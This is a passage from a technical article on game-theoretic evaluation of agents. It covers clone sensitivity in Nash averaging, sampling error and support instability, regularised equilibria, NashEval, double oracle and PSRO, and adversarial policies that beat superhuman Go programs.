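The proof in the paper's appendix has a gap here. Its lemma correctly shows that splitting B's mass between B and the copy, in any proportion, turns an equilibrium of the old matrix into one of the new matrix, and that merging the two masses turns a new equilibrium back into an old one. But the theorem is about the maximum-entropy equilibrium, and the lemma does not show that the split mixture has the highest entropy.

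The gap doesn't matter if the old matrix has only one equilibrium. Every new equilibrium must then merge back into that one, so the new equilibria differ only in how they divide B's mass, and the rule selects the one that divides it equally. This is why the example with the cycle works.

When there are several old equilibria, copies give some of them an advantage. Dividing a mass of p_B equally among *k* identical policies raises the entropy by p_B·log *k*. In terms of the old matrix, the rule therefore looks for the equilibrium with the largest

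H(p) + p_B·log *k*.

The second term favours equilibria that put more mass on B. In the example, *k* copies of B have a combined mass of k/(k + 1). With ten copies, that is 91%, and the Nash averages are −2.82 for C and −1.36 for D. If the copied policy has the same mass in every equilibrium, even 0, the second term is constant and the ranking stays the same.

Someone who wanted D to rank above C could therefore submit a copy of B. Nash averaging was designed to prevent this kind of manipulation, and it does so when the equilibrium is unique.

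Copies can also change who is tied for first. In a three-policy example from the previous section, with A, B and C relabelled F, G and H, F beats G by 0.4, G beats H by 0.4, and F and H draw. The equilibria are the mixtures of F and H in which F has at least half the probability. The rule picks half each, which leaves G tied for first. If a copy of F joins the pool, F, its copy and H get 1/3 each. G's Nash average falls to −0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = −0.13, which puts it last.

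The support is more stable than the scores. Because it is the essential set, adding a copy of a policy does not change which existing policies belong to it, although the copy itself joins if the original was a member. An evaluator who reports only the set of winners therefore avoids this problem. In noisy data the problem takes a different form, because measurement error usually breaks exact ties and small errors determine which equilibrium the evaluator sees.

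### Affinity entropy and other repairs

The simplest fix is to remove exact copies from the pool before solving the matrix. But two neural networks that play alike will have slightly different measured results, so the evaluator has to decide how similar two policies must be to count as copies.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, change the entropy formula instead. They point out that Shannon entropy, the usual formula, is sensitive to copies. If a player can choose A or any of *b* identical versions of B, the mixture with the highest Shannon entropy gives the versions of B a total probability of b/(1 + b) instead of 1/2. They raise this as a problem for games with more than two players and describe earlier work as guaranteeing full clone invariance in two-player zero-sum games, but the example above shows that the problem occurs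 in those games too.

Their replacement, affinity entropy, takes the similarity between policies into account. Let K_ij be the similarity of policies *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they are clones. In the version that the researchers use in their experiments, the affinity entropy of a mixture p is

1 − Σ_i (Σ_j K_ij·p_j / c_j)²,

where c_j is the square root of the sum of the squared similarities in column *j*.

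The formula becomes much simpler if clones have similarity 1 and all other pairs have similarity 0. For a group of *n* clones with total mass *m*, each c_j is √n, so each of the group's *n* rows contributes m²/n and the group as a whole contributes m². The affinity entropy is then

1 − (sum of the squared total masses of the groups).

This formula doesn't depend on the number of clones in each group. If an evaluator uses it to choose among the equilibria of the A, B, C, D example, A gets half the mass and all the versions of B share the other half. The scores of C and D stay at −2.0 and −2.1. The formula doesn't determine how clones divide their share, but the division doesn't affect any policy's score.

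Liu and colleagues tested their approach on 17 language models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging which of two answers was better. Their game has three players, one choosing a prompt and two choosing models. They then added up to 500 redundant prompts, selected because Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly on them. By the time they had added 250, Gemini 1.5 Pro's Elo ranking had dropped sharply. It stayed first in the equilibrium rankings based on affinity entropy, but the rankings based on Shannon entropy changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model judging its own answers may favour them, but this bias doesn't explain why only the affinity entropy rankings were stable.

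In practice, they estimate similarity from payoffs. Two policies count as more similar when the average squared difference between their results, taken over everything the other players could choose, is smaller. This handles near-copies, but in a meta-game between policies the average depends on the pool. Adding the copy of B lowers the average for A and B from (0² + 0² + 2² + 1.8²)/4 = 1.81 to 1.45, because A and B do equally well against this fifth opponent. A and B therefore count as more alike. The proof of exact clone invariance assumes that non-clones have similarity 0, so it doesn't cover this case.

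An evaluator can also avoid choosing an equilibrium by using deviation ratings, a related method, or by reporting each policy's lowest and highest scores across all the equilibria. Both scores can be computed by linear programming, and adding copies of a policy doesn't change them, because merging the clones' probabilities gives back the original set of equilibria. In the example, C scores between −3 and −1, and D between −3 and −1.2. C scores up to 2 points higher than D in some equilibria and up to 1.8 points lower in others, so the match results give no basis for ranking one above the other.

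## How errors in measured win rates change the equilibrium

Win rates are estimated from a sample of matches, so almost every entry in a payoff matrix is slightly wrong. Small errors barely affect how well the computed equilibrium performs against the pool, but they can completely change which policies the equilibrium contains.

### Small errors cost little in payoff

Suppose every entry of an estimated antisymmetric matrix is within *e* of its true value, and let p be an equilibrium of the estimated matrix. According to the estimates, p earns at least 0 against every policy in the pool. Its payoff against a policy is an average of matrix entries, weighted by mass, so the estimated payoff is also within *e* of the true one. The true payoff is therefore at least −*e* against every policy in the pool. For example, if every win rate is within 5 percentage points of the truth, *e* is 0.1 on the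 2*w* − 1 scale, and p wins at least 45% of its games against any policy in the pool.

If the matrix is not antisymmetric, the bound is 2*e*, because the estimates may understate what a player would earn by switching and overstate what the equilibrium earns, each by up to *e*. The second error can't happen in an antisymmetric matrix, where every mixture earns 0 against itself.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove the bound of *e* for Nash averaging, but they call this kind of continuity "quite weak" because the equilibrium itself can jump.

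### Small errors can change the support

The example adds a transitive part of size *t* to a cycle of three agents. In log-odds, A beats B by 1 + *t*, B beats C by 1 + *t*, and C beats A by 1 − 2*t*. As long as *t* is below 1/2, the agents form a cycle, and the formula for three-agent cycles gives masses of (1 + *t*)/3 for A and C and (1 − 2*t*)/3 for B. Once *t* passes 1/2, A beats both rivals and has all the mass.

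| *t* | C's win rate against A | Mass of A | Mass of B | Mass of C | Nash average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 55% | 47% | 7% | 47% | 0 |
| 0.49 | 50.5% | 49.7% | 0.7% | 49.7% | 0 |
| 0.51 | 49.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% | −1.51 |

Between the last two rows, C goes from barely beating A to barely losing to it, and C's equilibrium mass falls from almost half to zero. B drops from a tie for first place to a rating of −1.51, although its own win rates change by less than half a percentage point.

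At exactly *t* = 1/2, A and C draw, and every mixture of the two that gives A at least half the probability is an equilibrium. These range from the even mixture, which the equilibrium approaches as *t* rises towards 1/2, to A alone, which is the equilibrium for any larger *t*. A tiny change in the data near *t* = 1/2 can therefore move the equilibrium between a nearly even mixture and A alone.

The payoff bound still holds. If *t* is really 0.51 and an evaluator uses the equilibrium for 0.49, the mixture loses to A by 0.02. If *t* is really 0.49 and the evaluator picks A alone, A loses to C by 0.02. The mistake hardly matters to someone who wants a mixture that is hard to beat, but it matters to someone who reads the support as a list of winners, because it changes which policies are in the support.

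### How many matches are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of matches needed for a chosen *e*. If each result lies between −1 and 1, the average of *n* independent games is off by more than *e* with probability at most

2·exp(−n·e²/2).

Ten agents have 45 pairings. To have 95% confidence in all 45 averages at once, an evaluator can allow each a failure probability of 0.05/45. For *e* = 0.1, this requires

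n ≥ (2/e²)·log(2 × 45/0.05) = 200 × 7.5 ≈ 1,500 games per pairing,

or 67,500 games in all. Halving *e* quadruples the total to 270,000. For 50 agents, the number per pairing rises only to 2,160, but there are 1,225 pairings, so the total is about 2.6 million.

In the drone volleyball study described earlier, each pair of the ten policies played 500 games. The same formula gives *e* = 0.17, which guarantees that the equilibrium mixture wins at least 41% of its games against each of the ten. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution of results. Under the usual normal approximation, about 1,060 games per pairing would be enough for *e* = 0.1. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs of the same algorithm.

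Even 1,500 games per pairing are too few to determine reliably which policies are in the support. If *t* is really 0.51, C wins 49.5% of its games against A, but it would still win most of a 1,500-game series about 34% of the time. About a third of evaluators would report that A and C have roughly half the mass each, and nearly all the others would report A alone. It takes about 38,000 games to narrow the 95% confidence interval for this win rate to ±0.5 percentage points. A closer match would need more, and an evaluator doesn't know in advance how close the matches are.

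The error bound does rule out large masses for policies that do badly. Suppose that a policy loses to the estimated equilibrium by *L* in the measured results, with *L* greater than *e*. Its true loss is then at least L − e. The true equilibrium earns at least 0 against any mixture, including the estimated one, and none of its members earns more than *e* against that mixture. If the policy has a true mass of *m*, then

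−m(L − e) + (1 − m)e ≥ 0, so m ≤ e/L.

With *e* = 0.1, a policy that loses by 0.5 has a true mass of at most 20%. This upper bound never reaches 0, so it can show that a policy's mass is small but not that the policy is outside the support.

### Ranking from incomplete results

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* studies the same problem for α-Rank, which models players who keep switching to policies that do better against their current opponents. It ranks each combination of policies by how much of the time the players use it. The paper mostly analyzes a version in which only the direction of each comparison matters, so the ranking is exactly right if the evaluator knows which of the two policies does better in every relevant comparison.

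When the payoffs in every comparison differ by at least Δ, estimating each payoff to within Δ/2 is enough to get every comparison right. For ten agents, a Δ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the researchers' formula requires about 7,200 games per combination, with each order of seats counted separately. Evaluators seldom know Δ, so they also designed an algorithm that chooses matches as it goes. It keeps a confidence interval for each payoff, plays more games where the intervals in a comparison overlap, and drops the comparison once they separate. The method assumes no exact ties, since no number of games could resolve one.

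The researchers tested it in three settings:

- randomly generated two-player games in which one side wins and the other loses
- ten agents trained to play simulated soccer
- a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game, with three agents available to each player.

They drew match results at random from known payoff tables, so they could check the algorithm's answers.

The soccer agents required 900 comparisons, and the strict versions of the algorithm used all 100,000 allowed matches without finishing. Requiring more certainty sometimes produced more mistakes, because the algorithm spent most of its matches on a few close comparisons and played too few on the rest. In the random games, a looser rule that accepts slightly overlapping intervals needed roughly a tenth as many matches and made fairly few mistakes, but it loses the guarantee.

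The paper also calculates how uncertainty about payoffs affects the ranking. Comparisons with overlapping intervals could go either way, so 30 of them would allow about a billion sets of outcomes. Trying them all is unnecessary because a combination's ranking weight is 1 divided by the average time the players take to return to it. The weight is highest under the outcomes that bring the players back soonest and lowest under those that keep them away longest. Finding these outcomes is a shortest-path problem, which standard methods solve efficiently, and the solutions give a range for each weight.

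This shortcut doesn't always work for the Nash equilibrium, because the support can depend on the size of the margins as well as on which policy wins each pairing. For example, the hypothetical fourth Go program entered the support when the payoff scale changed, although every pairing kept the same winner.

### When part of the matrix is a prediction

The bound of *e* or 2*e* depends on the least accurate entry in the matrix, even if that entry has no effect on the result. This is a problem for evaluators who simulate some pairings and predict the others. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) considers games between a network's attacker and its defender, where estimating each payoff takes many runs of a slow simulator. Their method simulates the pairings that seem most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the rest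 with a model trained on earlier results.

A tighter bound weights each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium mixture plays the policy in that column, so errors in columns the opponent never plays do not affect it. A further version counts only the two harmful kinds of error, underestimating an alternative's payoff and overestimating the equilibrium's own.

To measure how tight the bounds are, Lanier and colleagues ran their method 240 times on games with 21 policies a side and known payoffs. Every bound held in every run. The standard bound was typically 11.4 times the actual exploitability within the pool, and the tightest new one was 2.3 times. These bounds require the true payoff matrix, so they can't be used on a new game. For that case, the paper gives a looser bound that assumes every unsimulated alternative earns the maximum payoff.

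The guarantee depends only on pairings that involve a member of either support, as it does when checking an equilibrium, so the evaluator can predict the rest without weakening it. If both supports have two members, the evaluator has to simulate 80 of the 441 pairings. If both have twelve, it has to simulate 360, so prediction avoids few simulations when the supports are large.

The researchers also compared their method with simulating every pairing as the pools grew over twelve rounds. They scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

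| Game | Exploitability with 256 simulator runs | Exploitability with 784 runs, simulating every pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial game with small supports | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.082 | 0.045 |

The difference in the first game could be due to chance, but full simulation was clearly better in Blotto. The results concern payoffs, so they don't show whether the method that used less computation found the right support.

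### Resampling the matches

The bootstrap can show how uncertain the support is. The evaluator randomly draws a new set of games with replacement from those already played, then recomputes the matrix and its equilibrium. After repeating this 1,000 times, the evaluator reports how often each policy was in the support. This requires no new matches, and solving each matrix takes little time.

In the three-agent example, suppose C won 49.5% of 1,500 games against A. A would be in the support every time, and B and C would each be in it about 34% of the time. These frequencies are more informative than reporting A as the only winner, but they don't measure mass. C's average mass would be about 17%, and B's would be below 1%.

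The frequencies are also uncertain. One standard error in C's measured win rate is 1.3 percentage points, or about 20 games. An error of up to that size in either direction is quite normal, and could put C's frequency anywhere between about 8% and 72%. A membership frequency of 34% is therefore not a 34% probability that C belongs to the true support.

Resampling also can't produce a result that never occurred, so a program that won all its recorded games against another wins all of them in every resample. Lanier and colleagues use a related procedure to decide which payoffs to simulate next. They give every policy some extra weight in case the resampled equilibria all agree but are wrong.

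### Smoothing the equilibrium

Another remedy is to change the game so that its equilibrium can't jump. A regularised equilibrium charges each player a penalty for concentrating its probability on a few policies. With a common choice of penalty, a player using mixture p against mixture q receives

pᵀAq − (ρ/2)·Σ_i p_i² + (ρ/2)·Σ_i q_i²,

where *ρ* sets the strength of the penalty. The middle term is smallest when p is even, and the last term keeps the game zero-sum.

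Two agents are enough to show the effect. If agent 1 beats agent 2 by a margin *m*, the ordinary equilibrium puts all its mass on agent 1, however small *m* is. In the regularised equilibrium, agent 1's mass is

1/2 + m/(2ρ),

up to a maximum of 1. The mass now changes gradually, and agent 2 leaves the support only when it loses by at least *ρ*.

In the three-agent example, C's mass also falls gradually once A starts to beat it.

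| A's win rate against C | A's margin in log-odds | C's mass, no penalty | C's mass, ρ = 0.01 | C's mass, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | −0.02 | 49.7% | 49.5% | 48% |
| 50.1% | 0.005 | 0% | 25% | 47.5% |
| 50.5% | 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* proves that a regularised equilibrium of this kind is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs. The mixture moves by at most 1/ρ times the size of the change in payoffs, where ρ is the strength of the regularisation. With ρ = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in a single policy's payoff gives a bound of 10, but no two mixtures are more than √2 (about 1.41) apart, so the bound rules nothing out. A larger ρ gives a useful bound, but the regularisation then changes the equilibrium more.

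The penalty reduces the payoff only slightly, since no policy beats a regularised equilibrium by ρ/2 or more in the matrix used to compute it. A more serious problem is that the support depends on *ρ*. When A's win rate is 50.5%, C is outside the support with no penalty or with ρ = 0.01, but gets 40% of the probability with ρ = 0.1. The penalty also makes the result sensitive to clones, because a player can reduce it by spreading probability over identical policies.

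### NashEval and its winners

NashEval, the method introduced in that September 2026 paper, takes its set of winners for each prompt or task from the support of a regularised equilibrium. Voters usually compare only a few agents on each prompt, so NashEval has to predict most of the results. It adjusts these predictions using the votes it does have. If a pair had a probability *s* of being shown to voters, the adjusted result is

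prediction + (actual vote − prediction)/s

when voters saw the pair, and just the prediction when they did not. Dividing by *s* makes up for the missing votes. With only one kind of comparison per pair, the adjusted result is right on average if either the predictions or the values of *s* are right. NashEval then learns from these adjusted results how the payoff matrix depends on the prompt.

The table gives results from the tests on language models and driving agents mentioned earlier. The winner score is twice the number of agents that appear in both the predicted and reference sets, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, so 1 is a perfect match.

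| Method | Exploitability, language models | Winner score, language models | Exploitability, driving agents | Winner score, driving agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.300 | 0.066 | 0.708 |
| NashEval without the adjustment | 0.398 | 0.287 | 0.068 | 0.713 |
| One equilibrium for all prompts or tasks | 0.423 | 0.246 | 0.105 | 0.505 |
| Pluralistic leaderboard | 0.470 | 0.242 | 0.217 | 0.556 |

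NashEval had the highest winner score in the language model test, but it was only 0.3. If the two sets being compared were the same size, they would share just 30% of their members. The test is hard because three AI judges and the models' benchmark scores determine the reference results for each prompt. The driving results show that a method can find winners better but choose a worse mixture. The pluralistic leaderboard, which selects a set of agents for a varied population, had a higher winner score than the single equilibrium but twice its exploitability.

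Votes from the website LM Arena also show how much the winners can vary. For English instruction-following prompts without code or mathematics, NashEval gave DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 43% each, while an equilibrium computed directly from the votes in that group gave GPT-4.1 58%. Nobody knows the true equilibrium, so the researchers don't treat this as a test of accuracy. They included groups with as few as 100 votes across 105 possible pairings, far too few to determine a support reliably.

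The regulariser also affects the winner score, because the researchers use the same penalty to compute the reference winners. In a simulation with three voters, they found little change for *ρ* up to 0.01 and slightly worse results at 0.1. When they raised *ρ* to 1, the score improved a little. They attribute this to the penalty shrinking the support, but the penalty favours spreading probability, which tends to enlarge it. A likelier explanation is that both sets of winners included more of the pool and so overlapped more.

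NashEval's penalty can also include the price of using each agent. In one experiment, the researchers rescaled prices so that the cheapest language model cost 0 and the most expensive cost 1, then multiplied them by various weights. With a weight of 0.3 and ρ = 0.01, in a pool of only those two models, the expensive one would have to win more than 64.5% of comparisons to be in the support. If it won 60%, voters would prefer its answers, but NashEval would list only the cheaper model as a winner.

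## Opponents missing from the pool

Playing more matches makes a payoff matrix more accurate but gives no information about policies outside it. In a pool of always-rock and always-scissors, the equilibrium puts all its mass on always-rock, which would lose every match to always-paper. Being in the support therefore doesn't prove that a policy is strong, because the equilibrium depends on which opponents the evaluator included.

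Exclusion from the support is no more reliable. Always-scissors has no mass in this pool, but its mass rises to 1/3 when always-paper joins.

### Exploitability inside and outside the pool

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, split the exploitability of a mixture into two parts:

exploitability in the base game = exploitability within the pool + discovery gap.

The discovery gap is how much more the best policy in the whole base game earns against the mixture than the best policy in the pool does. An exact equilibrium of the meta-game reduces the first part to 0 but need not reduce the second part, the discovery gap. For always-rock in the two-policy pool, the first part is 0 and the discovery gap is 1.

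Nobody can calculate the discovery gap from the payoff matrix. The base game may allow a policy that beats every member of the pool in every game. The members get the same results against each other whether or not it does, so the matrix and its equilibrium are the same. But the equilibrium's exploitability is 1 if such a policy exists and may be 0 if it doesn't.

*Virtual Double Oracle* warns that a missing opponent can still beat the reported mixture even if the pool contains every policy in the support of some equilibrium of the base game, because the evaluator may report a different mixture. Suppose A and B draw, A beats an outside policy C by 0.2, and C beats B by 1. Nothing beats A, so always playing A is an equilibrium of the whole game. But in a pool of A and B, every mixture is an equilibrium, and the maximum-entropy rule picks the one that plays each policy half the time. Against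 that mixture, C earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Any equilibrium of the base game that uses only policies from the pool is also an equilibrium of the pool. If the pool contains such an equilibrium and has no others, an evaluator who computes the pool's equilibrium exactly will find it. But an evaluator rarely knows whether the pool contains one.

### Double oracle and its stopping test

Double oracle, an algorithm that McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, searches for the missing opponents and adds them to the pool:

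1. Start with a small pool for each player.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the meta-game.
3. Search the whole base game for a best response to the equilibrium mixture.
4. If the best response earns more than the equilibrium does, add it to the pool and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm starts with a pool containing only always-rock, then adds always-paper and then always-scissors. The equilibrium is now an even mixture of the three, which no policy can beat on average, so the algorithm stops.

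Passing the test in step 4 certifies that the mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, because the search in step 3 covers every policy in that game and none of them gains. If the base game has finitely many deterministic policies, the algorithm must eventually pass the test, at worst after adding them all. The certificate applies to the mixture as a whole. To certify a single member, an evaluator has to run the test against that member alone.

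Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is the version for games too large to solve exactly. It estimates the payoff matrix from matches and uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response. Each new policy requires a full training run, so researchers usually stop when the computing budget runs out rather than when the test succeeds. They can also train the new policy against something other than the equilibrium. Training against an equal mixture of all earlier policies gives fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, and training against only the newest policy gives ordinary self-play (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2022, *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*).

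DeepMind applied a similar idea on a large scale in AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. DeepMind trained a growing league of agents, in which the exploiters mentioned earlier were opponents that the main agents had not yet learned to beat.

### When a larger pool has a worse equilibrium

Adding a best response fixes one weakness, but the next equilibrium may have a bigger one. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a game with three policies. These payoffs reproduce its results: policy 2 beats policy 1 by 1, policy 3 beats policy 2 by 2, and policies 1 and 3 draw.

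| Pool | Equilibrium | Best response | Exploitability of the equilibrium | Lowest exploitability of any mixture from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 1 | Policy 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | Always 2 | Policy 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Always 3 | None gains | 0 | 0 |

(The paper adds up the figures for both players, which doubles them.)

Exploitability rises from 1 to 2 when policy 2 joins the pool. The new equilibrium drops policy 1 because it loses to policy 2, although of the two, only policy 1 draws with policy 3. A mixture that keeps policy 1 is less exploitable. If it plays policy 2 with probability *x* and policy 1 otherwise, policy 2 earns 1 − *x* against it and policy 3 earns 2*x*. The larger of these is smallest at *x* = 1/3, where both are 2/3. This mixture is not an equilibrium of the pool, because it loses to policy 2, but its exploitability is a third of the equilibrium's.

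In a nine-policy version of the game, exploitability rises at every step except the last. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that the increase before convergence can be arbitrarily large. Exploitability also rises in training. In a game where players choose points on a two-dimensional landscape, McAleer and colleagues found that PSRO needed about five million episodes to become as hard to exploit as its random starting point.

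Their alternative, anytime double oracle, restricts one player to the pool, lets the opponent play anything and solves that game, which gives the mixture in the table's last column. A new policy only adds to the mixtures available, so the lowest exploitability can't rise as the pool grows. The exact version takes too much computation for large games, so the researchers also built one that trains a single opponent continuously while adjusting the mixture against it. Exploitability can rise in that version, but it rarely did in their experiments.

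A pool's equilibrium can be more exploitable by outside policies than another mixture of the same pool, and the size of the gap depends on the game. Wang, Ma and Wellman generated random zero-sum games with 200 policies and payoffs between −1,000 and 1,000, then drew pools of 3 to 13 policies. Over the 30 pools in their results, exploitability, counting both players, averaged 470 for the equilibrium and 222 for the least exploitable mixture. Policies in random games don't differ consistently in strength, so the gap is probably smaller in games where skill matters more.

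### Population effectivity

The last column of the table measures the pool rather than any particular mixture. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, call a version of this measure population effectivity. If q is a mixture from the pool and π is any policy in the base game, it is

max_q min_π u(q, π),

the best average payoff that the pool's owner can guarantee against an unrestricted opponent. In a symmetric zero-sum game, this is the lowest exploitability in the pool with its sign reversed. It is therefore −2/3 for the pool of policies 1 and 2. It never falls when the pool grows, and it is 0 exactly when the pool contains the support of an equilibrium of the base game.

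The researchers illustrate population effectivity with two players of rock-paper-scissors, one with all three moves in her pool and the other with only rock in his. In the equilibrium of this meta-game, she always plays paper and he always plays rock. Both strategies are fully exploitable, so the players have the same exploitability. But her pool has a population effectivity of 0, a perfect score, while his has −1.

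The distinction also matters in larger experiments. In one of the researchers' artificial games, a training method produced a pool whose reported mixture had an exploitability of 0.41, compared with about 0.13 for the best methods. But the pool's estimated population effectivity was −0.126, almost the same as for the best methods. The pool contained suitable policies, but the method combined them badly. *Virtual Double Oracle* reports a similar result in a small version of Goofspiel, a card-bidding game, where the method with the least exploitable play did not build the pool with the least exploitable equilibrium.

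A high score means that some mixture of the pool's policies is safe. It doesn't mean that any single policy is strong. A pool of always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors gets a perfect score, although each policy always loses to one of the others. Computing the score also requires a search through the whole base game, as computing exploitability does. Liu, Jia and colleagues could compute it for AlphaStar only by treating a table of 888 trained policies as the entire game, so no opponent outside those 888 counted. For Google Research Football, a simulated football game with 11 players a side, they considered both measures too hard to compute reliably and compared goal differences against built-in bots instead.

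Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that pool results alone can also be a poor guide to which policy to add next. For any rule that chooses the training mixture from the payoff matrix, such as a Nash equilibrium or an equal mixture, and for any *N*, there is a game with *N* policies in which PSRO either never covers an equilibrium or does so only after adding every policy. In some games with 100 policies and an equilibrium of three, such a rule needs 99 additions. A rule that uses payoffs from outside the pool would need at most five, but an evaluator of a large game doesn't have those payoffs. The researchers' practical method trains several candidates, estimates how exploitable the pool would be after adding each one, and keeps the best.

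### What a learned opponent can prove

In large games, the best response in the stopping test is a neural network trained against the mixture. Such an opponent β can't earn more than the true best response:

u(β, p) ≤ max_π u(π, p).

If β earns 0.3 against the mixture p, the exploitability of p is at least 0.3. If β earns nothing, exploitability may be 0, or training may have been too short or settled on a poor strategy, so a PSRO run that has found an equilibrium looks the same as one whose latest training failed.

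*Virtual Double Oracle* states that a proper audit would require a guarantee on how accurate the two best-response values are. If they are guaranteed to be within ε_1 and ε_2 of the truth, their sum gives the exploitability to within ε_1 + ε_2. Reinforcement learning gives no such guarantee in games like Go. How much a failed attack shows therefore depends on the effort behind it, so an evaluator who reports one should also report how long the attacker trained and what access it had.

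### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

For years, nobody could beat the best Go programs in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. Each adversary started from random play and trained only against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early checkpoints and moving on to stronger ones that searched further ahead. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

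The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used for KataGo. The researchers then modified KataGo to stop it from passing while the result was still open, and repeated the attack. The second adversary, called cyclic, got KataGo to leave a large ring of its own stones open to capture. Training it took less than 14% of KataGo's computing power.

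The table also includes two later cyclic adversaries from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The last column converts each win rate *w* into a lower bound on exploitability, 2*w* − 1. Search counts are the number of positions searched per move.

| Adversary | KataGo version | Positions searched by KataGo | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 2022 | None | 99.9% | 0.998 |
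| Cyclic | 2022, with the passing fix | None | 100% of 1,048 games | 1.00 |
| Cyclic | 2022, with the passing fix | 4,096 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
| Cyclic | 2022 | 10 million | 72% | 0.44 |
| Retrained cyclic | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| Retrained again | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |

Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions. The adversaries lose to human amateurs. The cyclic attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

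In a pool of KataGo and one amateur, the equilibrium puts all its mass on KataGo. Adding the cyclic adversary, which wins 95.7% of its games against KataGo, can change that. If KataGo always beats the amateur and the amateur always beats the adversary, the formula for three-agent cycles gives KataGo 34%, the adversary 34% and the amateur 31%. The amateur is now in the support, so the Nash average ranks the amateur level with KataGo. A professional who also beat the adversary would take the amateur's place.

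KataGo's developer responded to the attacks by adding positions from the adversaries' games to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested the newer versions by retraining the adversary against them. The adversary still won most of its games, though by smaller margins. The researchers conclude that this training made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness at the scale KataGo used. The falling figures in the last column don't prove that exploitability fell by the same amount, because each is only a lower bound and the amount of search differs between them.

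Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in a replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang, Gleave and colleagues, the opponent that Timbers's team trained won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it searched 800 positions a move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the spinning-top argument of Czarnecki and colleagues, which implies that cycles should become rarer as players get stronger. The result shows that a pool of strong players can look almost perfectly transitive while leaving out an opponent that beats the best of them. It does not quite refute the argument, which concerns agents of similar, high skill, because the adversary is a weak player overall.

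### Exact exploitability in larger games

Researchers often avoid learned opponents by computing exact exploitability in very small games. They usually use Leduc hold'em, which has only 936 situations in which a player must act, so a program can learn nearly all of them by repetition. For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five larger games, each with about 6 million to 27 million such situations. The games are a form of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each computation takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

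They used it to compare seven training algorithms. For every algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then trained the best five again with ten new seeds each. That makes 7,000 runs, each lasting 10 million steps.

Three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards moves that led to higher rewards, had the lowest exploitability, at about the same level. PSRO did poorly in three of the hidden-move games. In one version of Hex it sometimes found an exact equilibrium, but the same settings failed with other seeds. PSRO aims to return an equilibrium of its own pool, so most of its measured exploitability presumably came from policies it had never found. It is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the base game eventually, but that was little help within 10 million steps.

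The researchers acknowledge limits to this result. They tested only the original PSRO and not its many successors, four of the five games resemble one another, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving with more training. They also published every run because they had predicted the result before tuning the methods.

Their study also offers some support for ranking by matches. They played selected policies from the seven methods against each other and against a near-exact equilibrium strategy. The ranking was similar to the one by exploitability. The policy-gradient methods beat or matched the rest, and PSRO was among the weakest. Rudolph and colleagues regard such matches as hard to interpret in general, because policies can beat each other in cycles and each paper uses different opponents. This pool, however, was unusually broad and included an opponent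 close to perfect play.

### Agents selected by beating fixed opponents

Training against a fixed opponent can reward an agent for exploiting that opponent's mistakes. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a language model to write and improve game-playing programs. They tried to avoid this problem by replacing the opponent with the best program so far whenever progress levelled off. They also measured exploitability in three small games, which was an independent check on the results because the system did not use exploitability as an objective.

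A new search procedure that the system had learned reduced exploitability in all three games. In Leduc hold'em, it did better with 100 simulated games per move than the standard procedure did with 1,000. But another component, which inferred an opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions, made the programs easier to exploit.

| Game | Exploitability without the component | Exploitability with it |
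|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.47 | 0.57 |

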